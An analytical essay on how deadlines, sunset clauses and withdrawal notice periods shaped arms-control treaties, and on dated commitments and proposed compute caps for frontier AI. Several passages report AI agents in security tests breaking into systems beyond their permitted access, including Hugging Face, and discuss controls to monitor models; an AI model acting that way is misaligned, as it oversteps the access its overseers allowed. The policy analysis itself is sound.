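The Montreal Protocol's adjustments offer a rare chance to separate the effect of a timetable from the selection effect. Many governments had ratified a treaty that required them to halve their use of CFCs, and within a few years the adjustments required them to stop altogether, by a date that had not been set when they joined. Most industrialised members met it. The test is imperfect, because the members agreed to the new dates by consensus and could by then see that substitutes were coming. Their compliance is still stronger evidence that a timetable can change behaviour than a high compliance rate among governments that knew the dates when they joined.

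## What happens when the restraint itself has an end date

The Montreal Protocol set dates by which its members had to stop using CFCs, but no date on which the ban would end. Other agreements include a sunset, a date on which a restriction ends unless the parties renew it. New START had both a compliance deadline and a sunset. The United States and Russia had to bring their long-range forces under its ceilings by 5 February 2018, and the ceilings ended on 5 February 2026, so the full limits applied for eight years. The Moscow Treaty expired on the same day as its compliance deadline.

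### Why governments want an end date

Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, studied a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and found that they typically have a limited duration. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements have an end date, as do just over half of the environmental ones. Koremenos attributes this to uncertainty, since a government that cannot tell whether an agreement will still suit it in ten years may refuse to sign one without an end date.

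Suppose a fifteen-year agreement is worth 3 a year to a government now, but there is an even chance that after five years it will be worth −7 a year instead. If the government cannot leave, the first five years are worth 15 and the last ten are worth 10 × (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 7) = −20, for a total of −5, so it won't sign. If the agreement ends after five years unless both sides renew, the government gains 15 and risks nothing afterwards. If the rival faces the same odds independently, both will want to renew one time in four, which adds an expected 7.5.

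Governments also want to keep control over their own affairs. Finke expects this to matter especially for AI, where a government's view of the risks may change quickly. Finke argues that a party with too little freedom to leave an agreement is more likely to cheat.

### What a known end does beforehand

A party has less to lose by cheating as an agreement nears its end date, just as it does at the last stage of a reduction. If cheating would gain a party 8 but end a rival's restraint worth 3 a year, the party complies when three years are left, because it would lose 9. When two years are left it would lose only 6, so it cheats. The prospect of renewal can prevent this. With two years left and an even chance of another ten, the party would lose 6 + 15 = 21 on average by cheating, so it complies.

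Parties can also design a weapon, order materials and train crews without cheating, then start building the day after the restriction ends. If each expects the others to do this, each has a reason to start early. A government that wants better terms at renewal can threaten to let the agreement lapse. Finke notes that a known end date also gives interested groups a moment to concentrate their pressure on governments.

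### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited capital ships, meaning battleships and other warships of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches, not counting aircraft carriers. Japan could have 315,000 tons of replacement ships against 525,000 each for Britain and the United States. The text in HM Stationery Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) leads to these dates:

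| Date | What fell due or ended |
|---|---|
| 17 February 1924 | Owners finish making surplus ships unfit for war, for example by removing their guns |
| 17 February 1925 | Owners finish scrapping them |
| 12 November 1931 | End of the halt on starting new capital ships |
| 31 December 1934 | Last day for a notice that would end the treaty in 1936 |
| 31 December 1936 | Earliest end of the treaty |

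The two scrapping deadlines were counted from the treaty's entry into force on 17 August 1923, so slow ratification delayed them. The building halt ran for ten years from 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened, regardless of when the treaty took effect. During the halt, Britain could still build two new ships, the United States could finish two, and France and Italy could each start replacements in 1927 and 1929.

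The American scrapping list had 28 ships, 13 of them unfinished. The negotiators also planned for building to resume gradually. Under the replacement tables, Britain and the United States could each start fifteen ships between 1931 and 1939, one or two a year, as older ones retired.

That gradual return never happened. The five powers agreed in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 not to start these replacements from 1931 to 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. This saved money during the Depression, but it moved the end of the halt to the day the whole treaty could end.

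The treaty would continue after 1936 unless a party gave two years' notice, and one party's notice would end it for everyone. Japanese naval officers had long resented the lower limit, and Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the notice deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Time magazine wrote that the world had long expected this. At a conference in London a year later, Japan demanded equality, then walked out in January 1936. Britain, France and the United States then signed a weaker treaty, which limited the size of ships but not the total tonnage of each fleet.

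The two years gave every navy time to prepare. Japanese designers had begun work on a new battleship in 1934, and Japan's navy built support ships that it could quickly convert into aircraft carriers. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty ended. The United States started one that October, and Japan started the Yamato in November. At about 64,000 tons, the Yamato was nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000.

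The treaty still achieved a long pause. Apart from Britain's two permitted ships, none of the three largest navies started building a battleship between 1922 and the end of 1936. A permanent treaty might not have kept Japan in any longer, since Japan announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations, which had no end date. The 1930 change probably did more harm than the end date, because it replaced a gradual return to building with a single day on which everyone could start.

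### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme on 14 July 2015, in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return, the other governments and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions. The limits took effect on 16 January 2016 and had different end dates:

| Due to end | Restriction |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN restrictions on trade in conventional arms with Iran |
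| October 2023 | UN restrictions on Iran's missile work |
| October 2025 | The procedure for restoring UN sanctions |
| January 2026 | Cap of 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium |
| January 2031 | Enrichment limit of 3.67 per cent and stockpile limit of 300 kg |
| 2036 and 2041 | Extra monitoring of centrifuge parts, then of uranium supplies |

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date, but the special limits on its nuclear program were set to expire on staggered dates. This was a compromise, since Iran would not accept those limits forever. While they held, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before. President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that this breakout time could shrink almost to zero by about the thirteenth year, as Iran brought in better centrifuges. By then,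 even if inspectors had detected a violation immediately, it might have been too late to stop Iran from producing enough material for a bomb.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, citing the sunsets among his reasons. None of the limits on enrichment had expired, and the first important one had almost eight years to run. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in stages, and in April 2021 it started enriching to 60 per cent. The deal failed long before the limits were due to expire, so we don't know whether Iran would have rushed for a bomb once they did.

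The earlier end dates predictably led to disputes over renewal. In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend the arms restrictions on Iran, and only one other member voted in favor. In October 2023 Britain, France and Germany kept their own missile sanctions after the UN ones lapsed, arguing that Iran had broken the deal.

#### Snapback and its deadline

The deal also included snapback, a procedure for restoring the lifted sanctions. Any party to the deal could start it by reporting a serious violation, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but under snapback it could veto the resolution to keep them lifted. The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, but most of the Council said it had lost the right by leaving the deal.

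Snapback would lapse on 18 October 2025, so anyone who wanted to use it had to begin by about 18 September. Britain, France and Germany did so on 28 August. They offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran let inspectors back into its damaged sites, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The sides did not agree. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four. The sanctions returned on 28 September, 20 days before the procedure would have lapsed.

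The deadline forced a decision that European governments had put off for years. It also left little time for a settlement, and if they had waited, they would have lost their strongest threat. If snapback had lasted until 2031, as long as the limits on enrichment, they could have kept the threat in reserve.

The sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China do not accept them. On 1 September 2026 France announced a vote that month on renewing the panel that monitors them, which both governments opposed (Brunnstrom 2026, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). Nine days later Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, described the sanctions committee as paralysed. Snapback can restore sanctions despite a veto, but governments still have to enforce them.

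By then, military force had overtaken the deal. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 14 June that opened 60 days of negotiation, but Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) explained that any relief from UN sanctions depended on the divided Council. Trump was still threatening new strikes in late October. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had no access to the key sites since June 2025, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. Before the strikes, it estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Iran told the agency in November that inspections could not resume under American military threat (JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume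 inspections until US military threat removed*).

### New START

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both met the limits on time in February 2018, when the United States declared 1,350 warheads and Russia 1,444. The treaty had a ten-year term, and the two governments could renew it once, for up to five years.

The first Trump administration held out for a wider agreement that would include China instead of renewing New START. President Biden took office sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire, and the United States and Russia extended it for the full five years two days before the deadline. This kept the limits in place but used the only extension the treaty allowed.

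Verification broke down before the limits expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while the West sought its defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the limits. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, and that both sides said they were still observing the caps. For the treaty's last three years, each government had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's claim.

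In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump never formally accepted, and the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that he still wanted China in any new agreement. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, said extending the treaty would not have helped the United States even if it had been legally possible. He pointed to Russia's shorter-range weapons, which the treaty did not cover, and to China's growing arsenal. China says the two larger powers must cut first. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

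Nothing binding has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, but they announced no limits.

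By early December 2026 the gap had lasted ten months. The gap between the end of START I in December 2009 and the start of New START was longer, at fourteen months, but less worrying because the two governments signed the new treaty four months into it and needed the rest of the time only for ratification. Both countries can also expand their deployed forces quickly now. According to estimates cited by Fox News, each has about 4,000 warheads and deploys about 1,700 on long-range forces, so either could put stored warheads back on missiles without making new ones.

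The Washington naval treaty continued unless a party acted to end it, while New START ended unless both governments acted to keep it. After 2021, keeping it would have required a new agreement. Automatic continuation would not have bound a government determined to leave, as Japan showed with the naval treaty. But it might have kept New START's caps in place in 2026, when Russia had offered to observe them and the United States had merely not agreed.

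### Leaving early: withdrawal and notice

Most agreements let a party withdraw before any end date if it gives notice. The periods vary widely:

| Agreement | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years, ending the treaty for all | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | North Korea |
| New START | Three months | Nobody |
| ABM Treaty | Six months | United States |
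| INF Treaty | Six months | United States |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Twelve months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate | One year, and no notice in the first three years | United States, twice |

If a treaty allows withdrawal but sets no notice period, the default in international law is twelve months' notice. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that more than half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample depart from this default. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analyses notice periods in 86 agreements. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement and places that figure at the 28th percentile of that data, so about seven in ten of the agreements set a period at least that long. New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty require only three months, although a sudden exit from a nuclear treaty is more dangerous than one from a typical trade agreement. Governments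 seem to value the freedom to react to a threat more than a long warning that another party is leaving.

Longer notice periods may make governments more willing to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory, which draws on Koremenos and Nau. The right to leave protects a government if circumstances change, and a long notice period makes it harder for others to leave suddenly for their own advantage. The data cannot show which notice period works best because they cover only what governments agreed to, not what happened when one left.

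For an arms agreement, one can estimate the minimum from the rule for timely detection. When a party leaves openly, the others have enough warning if

notice period + breakout time > time to respond

If a party needs 24 months to rebuild a missile force and its rival needs eight months to respond, three months' notice is more than enough. But if the party has done its design work and stockpiled parts in advance, rebuilding may take only four months. Three months' notice then gives the rival seven months when it needs eight, while a year's notice would give it sixteen. Negotiators who expect parties to prepare therefore need longer notice or limits on preparation.

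Long notice is a disadvantage when the threat comes from outside the agreement, because members must stay bound while an outsider catches up. A government that finds withdrawal too slow or too damaging may instead suspend its obligations, as Russia did with New START and Ukraine with the Mine Ban Treaty, though neither treaty provides for suspension. The Washington treaty allowed a party at war to suspend most of its obligations after notifying the others, who would then consult on temporary changes.

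North Korea found a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to wait only the one remaining day. Many governments, including the United States, still do not recognise the withdrawal. The treaty could have prevented this argument by stating that a suspended notice must start again. The question could return, because Iran is debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026).

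Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but its rules prevented withdrawal before 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Biden won and brought the country back 107 days after it left. The delay protected American membership more than American policy, since Trump had said in 2017 that the country would immediately stop carrying out the agreement. When he gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year bar on giving notice had expired, and the United States was out within a year.

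## Dates already set for AI companies and regulators

No treaty sets a timetable for limiting AI, but companies, governments and campaigners have been attaching dates to promises about AI since 2024. Most of these dates are deadlines for publishing a policy, hiring an auditor or agreeing on a text. A few of the promises limit capability by delaying the training, release or use of a model until a set date.

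### Safety frameworks by the Paris summit

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to describe how the company would test its models for severe risks, what level of risk it would treat as intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that level. Four more companies signed later. The commitments were voluntary, with nobody assigned to check compliance and no set consequence for missing the date.

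Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, though Google DeepMind's was a few days old. Naver of South Korea and the American start-up Magic published theirs in the summer of 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI followed in February 2025, the month of the summit. Twelve of the twenty companies had a framework by the end of that month. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI were among those that did not.

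Companies published seven frameworks in one month, after two in the previous eight months, which is fairly good evidence that the date prompted them. But the promise was shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because writing a document is easy for a large company and none of the seven had to hold back a model to publish one.

xAI met the date only with a draft, which applied to future models that the company was not yet developing. It promised a revised version within three months. That date passed in May 2025 with nothing published, and the final version appeared in August. xAI paid no penalty for the delay.

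The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. This promise could limit capability, but it depends on a condition and has no date, and each company judges whether its own model has crossed the threshold. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it was keeping the commitments.

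California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has since made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and kept its own policy alongside it. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. A regulator can easily enforce the filing date for such a document, but may still not learn from it how the company makes its decisions.

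### The European Union's staged dates

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. National authorities enforce most of them, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the most general models. A company that uses AI for a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable. The dates below come from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026).

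| Obligation | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Eight prohibited practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
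| Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| National test environments for new AI systems | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan.

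Lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that they agreed to the postponement because the technical standards that show companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that would assess each system. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to finish by the end of April 2025, but they did not. The Commission then missed its own date of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*. Joerg Heidrich, a German IT lawyer, said the August 2026 date had been practically impossible to meet, as reported in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

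The EU set deadlines for AI companies before the groundwork for meeting them was done. Negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty made much the same mistake when they set a ten-year deadline for destroying the weapons before most of the destruction plants existed. In the EU, though, companies could not finish their work because regulators were late with theirs.

Industry pressure also played a part. American and European technology firms had lobbied for looser rules, according to media reports cited in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, and Washington had also raised concerns. When Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, announced the proposal in November 2025, she said it was "not about backing down from the rules". Lobbying alone cannot explain the delay, because the missing standards were a real obstacle, but it may explain why lawmakers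 moved the date instead of putting more people to work on the standards.

#### A condition that lawmakers turned back into a date

The Commission originally proposed that the rules for stand-alone systems would apply after a transition period, which would begin once the standards were ready, according to the leasing industry's trade body, Leaseurope. If the standards were never ready, the rules would still have applied on 2 December 2027. The plan combined a condition with a final date, much as Finke recommends for AI agreements.

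Parliament and the Council of member governments dropped the condition and kept the final date. Companies now know exactly when they must comply, and nobody has to decide whether a standard is good enough. But the rules can no longer apply early if the standards are ready early, and if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027. The Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, though they may well expect one after getting the first.

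The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original August deadline. For eight months, companies could not be sure whether that deadline would hold. Those that had spent money to be ready on time got no benefit, while those that had waited saved the expense. Governments learned a similar lesson from the Mine Ban Treaty's easy extensions.

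The postponement also gives sellers of stand-alone systems sixteen more months to put products on the market that may never have to meet the requirements. A high-risk system already on sale when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design, although public authorities must eventually comply regardless.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the change from the other direction, arguing that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time without fixing this. The delay does help with the problem that lawmakers named, because standards bodies can finish their work, but it doesn't help a company that finds the finished requirements too heavy.

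#### What the EU did not postpone

The rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, kept their original dates, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Since August 2025, the makers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

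Companies that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model must also assess and reduce the severe risks it could pose. This threshold falls within the range of compute caps that researchers have proposed, but a company that crosses it takes on extra duties and may continue training. The Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a particular model if it finds that the model poses a serious risk, but this power is not tied to a date.

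### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised four layers of checks:

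- controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

The controls also have to stop models from breaking into other computer systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases where models being tested reached systems they were not supposed to.

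Two months later, on 3 December, the White House announced milestones it had agreed with the companies, which CNA (2026) listed from a Reuters report. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put in place controls against unexpected access. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, as the companies only "will aim to" have it review their compliance by that date.

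A company had 28 days to hire an auditor, which is little time for one starting from nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let outside evaluators work inside their offices, so the deadline was probably harder for the other four to meet.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore hire the auditor it prefers, and two auditors could reach different verdicts on similar controls. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. The main pressure on the six companies is that anyone will be able to see in January whether they have named their auditors. It will be much harder to see whether an auditor finds anything wrong and whether the company then fixes it.

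On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' second deadline.

### Dates requested from governments

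Campaigners and officials have also asked governments to reach an agreement by a certain date. On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning things AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. The organisers offered examples, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but left governments to choose the lines.

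Fifteen months is short for an international agreement, but there is a precedent. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban on antipersonnel mines, and 122 of them did. Canada ran the negotiations and went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. Doing the same for AI would leave out the United States and China, where most frontier models are developed.

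With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no such agreement exists. The closest is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies backed on 9 November, according to the Canadian news site BetaKit. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The call sets no common red lines or deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it.

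Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he wanted market access to depend on accepting the call's principles. If governments did this, outsiders would lose trade, as they did under the Montreal Protocol.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The summit's joint call was only for governments to "begin discussions", according to a report from the UN's own news service carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

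Guterres also wanted governments to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His request is not binding, and he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for it during nearly all of the one-year period he set.

When governments promised in May 1995 to complete the test ban, they had already been negotiating it for more than a year. They have not begun negotiating a framework for AI, so the goal looks much further off than the date suggests. A framework for managing risk would also restrict nothing unless governments wrote limits into it.

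### Dates that limit capability

So far, the only dated limits on frontier capability are ones that companies set for themselves. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks (Kahn 2026, in Fortune) after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026. That pause is over, but two limits that Anthropic announced on 30 November are still in effect.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic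 Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to security and safety work, and is moving more than a hundred others.

Under the other limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the wait experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier company.

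#### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025.

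The AI Futures Project, which wrote the Plan A scenario, thinks the delay achieves much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate from the group's model that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

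The figure is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not its research. Staff can keep testing new methods in the meantime, so the January run will presumably start with better methods than a November run would have. Amodei had partly conceded this in the notes to his essay, where he wrote that smaller-scale research would continue and offset some, but by no means all, of the delay.

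Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. Amodei compares six weeks with the gap between rival companies, and by that standard Anthropic is giving up a fair part of its position. Lifland estimates when AI will become dangerous, which depends on far more than the starting date of one run. Both could be right, in which case the delay sets Anthropic back considerably with very little benefit to the world. But Lifland's number comes from a model of how AI research speeds itself up, and nobody can yet test such a model against events.

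Lifland rates the 14-day wait more highly. If Anthropic kept to it while AI accelerates its own development, the group's model predicts a median delay of about two weeks before AI can fully automate AI research, and about four weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work. The effects add up because the wait applies to each new frontier model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. Lifland also sees value in practising the method before anyone needs a longer version.

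#### Who can check it

Nobody outside Anthropic can readily confirm either limit. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical software blog Tech Trenches, points out that no outsider saw the original November date and none will see pretraining start. The 14-day wait exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. Evaluators inside Anthropic could in principle check both limits, but thezvi reports that the companies have not given them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

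There is still some reason to believe that the delay is real. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed on 26 October, in the filing for its public share sale, that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month. A company that misleads investors in such a filing risks legal action. The filing is therefore a stronger guarantee than an essay, for the reason Fearon gave about announcements that are damaging to break.

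Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 per cent higher on the day the essay was published, so investors did not seem to think the delay would be expensive. Part of the rise may have come from funds that had to buy the shares because Anthropic was joining a major stock index that day.

The six-week delay is a minimum. Amodei said that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, so the end of the delay depends on a condition as well as a date, and Anthropic alone decides whether it has met the condition. Guterres had already warned in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). No other frontier company has announced a matching delay.

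## Proposed schedules for limiting frontier AI development

Anthropic's own limits last for weeks, and Anthropic decides when they end. Researchers have drafted schedules for governments that would last years or decades, but no government has adopted one. None of the drafts gives an amount and a date for every stage, because the researchers mostly worked out the parts that interested them and left the rest to negotiators.

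### Five years under one cap

Finke proposes a compute cap that would bind the NATO countries and China for five years. A new organisation would spend those years drafting relaxation conditions, the tests that parties must meet before they loosen a limit on AI. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties accepted the conditions, they would raise the cap in steps as they met them. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let the agreement end.

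The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments unsure how to protect the ozone layer promised mainly to study the problem. The Montreal Protocol set limits two years later. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast to follow that order, so the limits would come first and the parties would postpone only the rules for lifting them.

The two-year extension would also need agreement. A government that wanted the cap to end could reject the draft conditions, refuse the extension and be free of the cap after five years, much as New START lapsed because neither side had to renew it. Finke requires consent because governments disagree about how risky AI is, and some would not sign if an outside body could impose conditions they found too lax or too strict. In a variation, an agreed subset of the parties could approve the conditions, which would stop a small member from blocking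 everyone else, but the United States and China would presumably both insist on belonging to the subset.

Members could also leave earlier, on four months' notice, after extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to train a model at the cap and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice the day construction began could leave the day construction finished. If the member took two months to detect the site, it could leave only two months after the outsider was ready to train. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

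### Caps with no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, wants a much longer halt. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty to postpone superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades.

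The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times higher than that maximum, and exceeding it brings extra duties, not a ban. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach a dangerous level of capability, and they think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

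The treaty would have unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and amendments would need its consensus. Scher and colleagues list possible grounds for lifting the limits, including a research field with a several-year record of solving alignment problems and a single global AI project under international monitoring, but leave the details open.

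A country could withdraw on twelve months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year it would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards the other members could still sabotage or bomb its facilities as a last resort if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A government that left because it wanted to race would be unlikely to give up its chips first, so the clause would probably be more useful as a warning of the consequences than as a way to make it cooperate.

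Scher and colleagues also describe six stages that could lead to the treaty and beyond it:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them.
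4. The treaty takes effect, with its caps and its restrictions on research.
5. Governments and researchers work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. They build superintelligence, using the solutions they have found.

The stages have no dates, and Scher and colleagues call them a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The earlier stages build trust and inspection methods, and all the binding limits take effect together in the fourth. In START I, by contrast, each stage reduced the weapons being limited. Without dates, neither government could show that the other was late. Algeria made the same complaint about nuclear disarmament in 2010.

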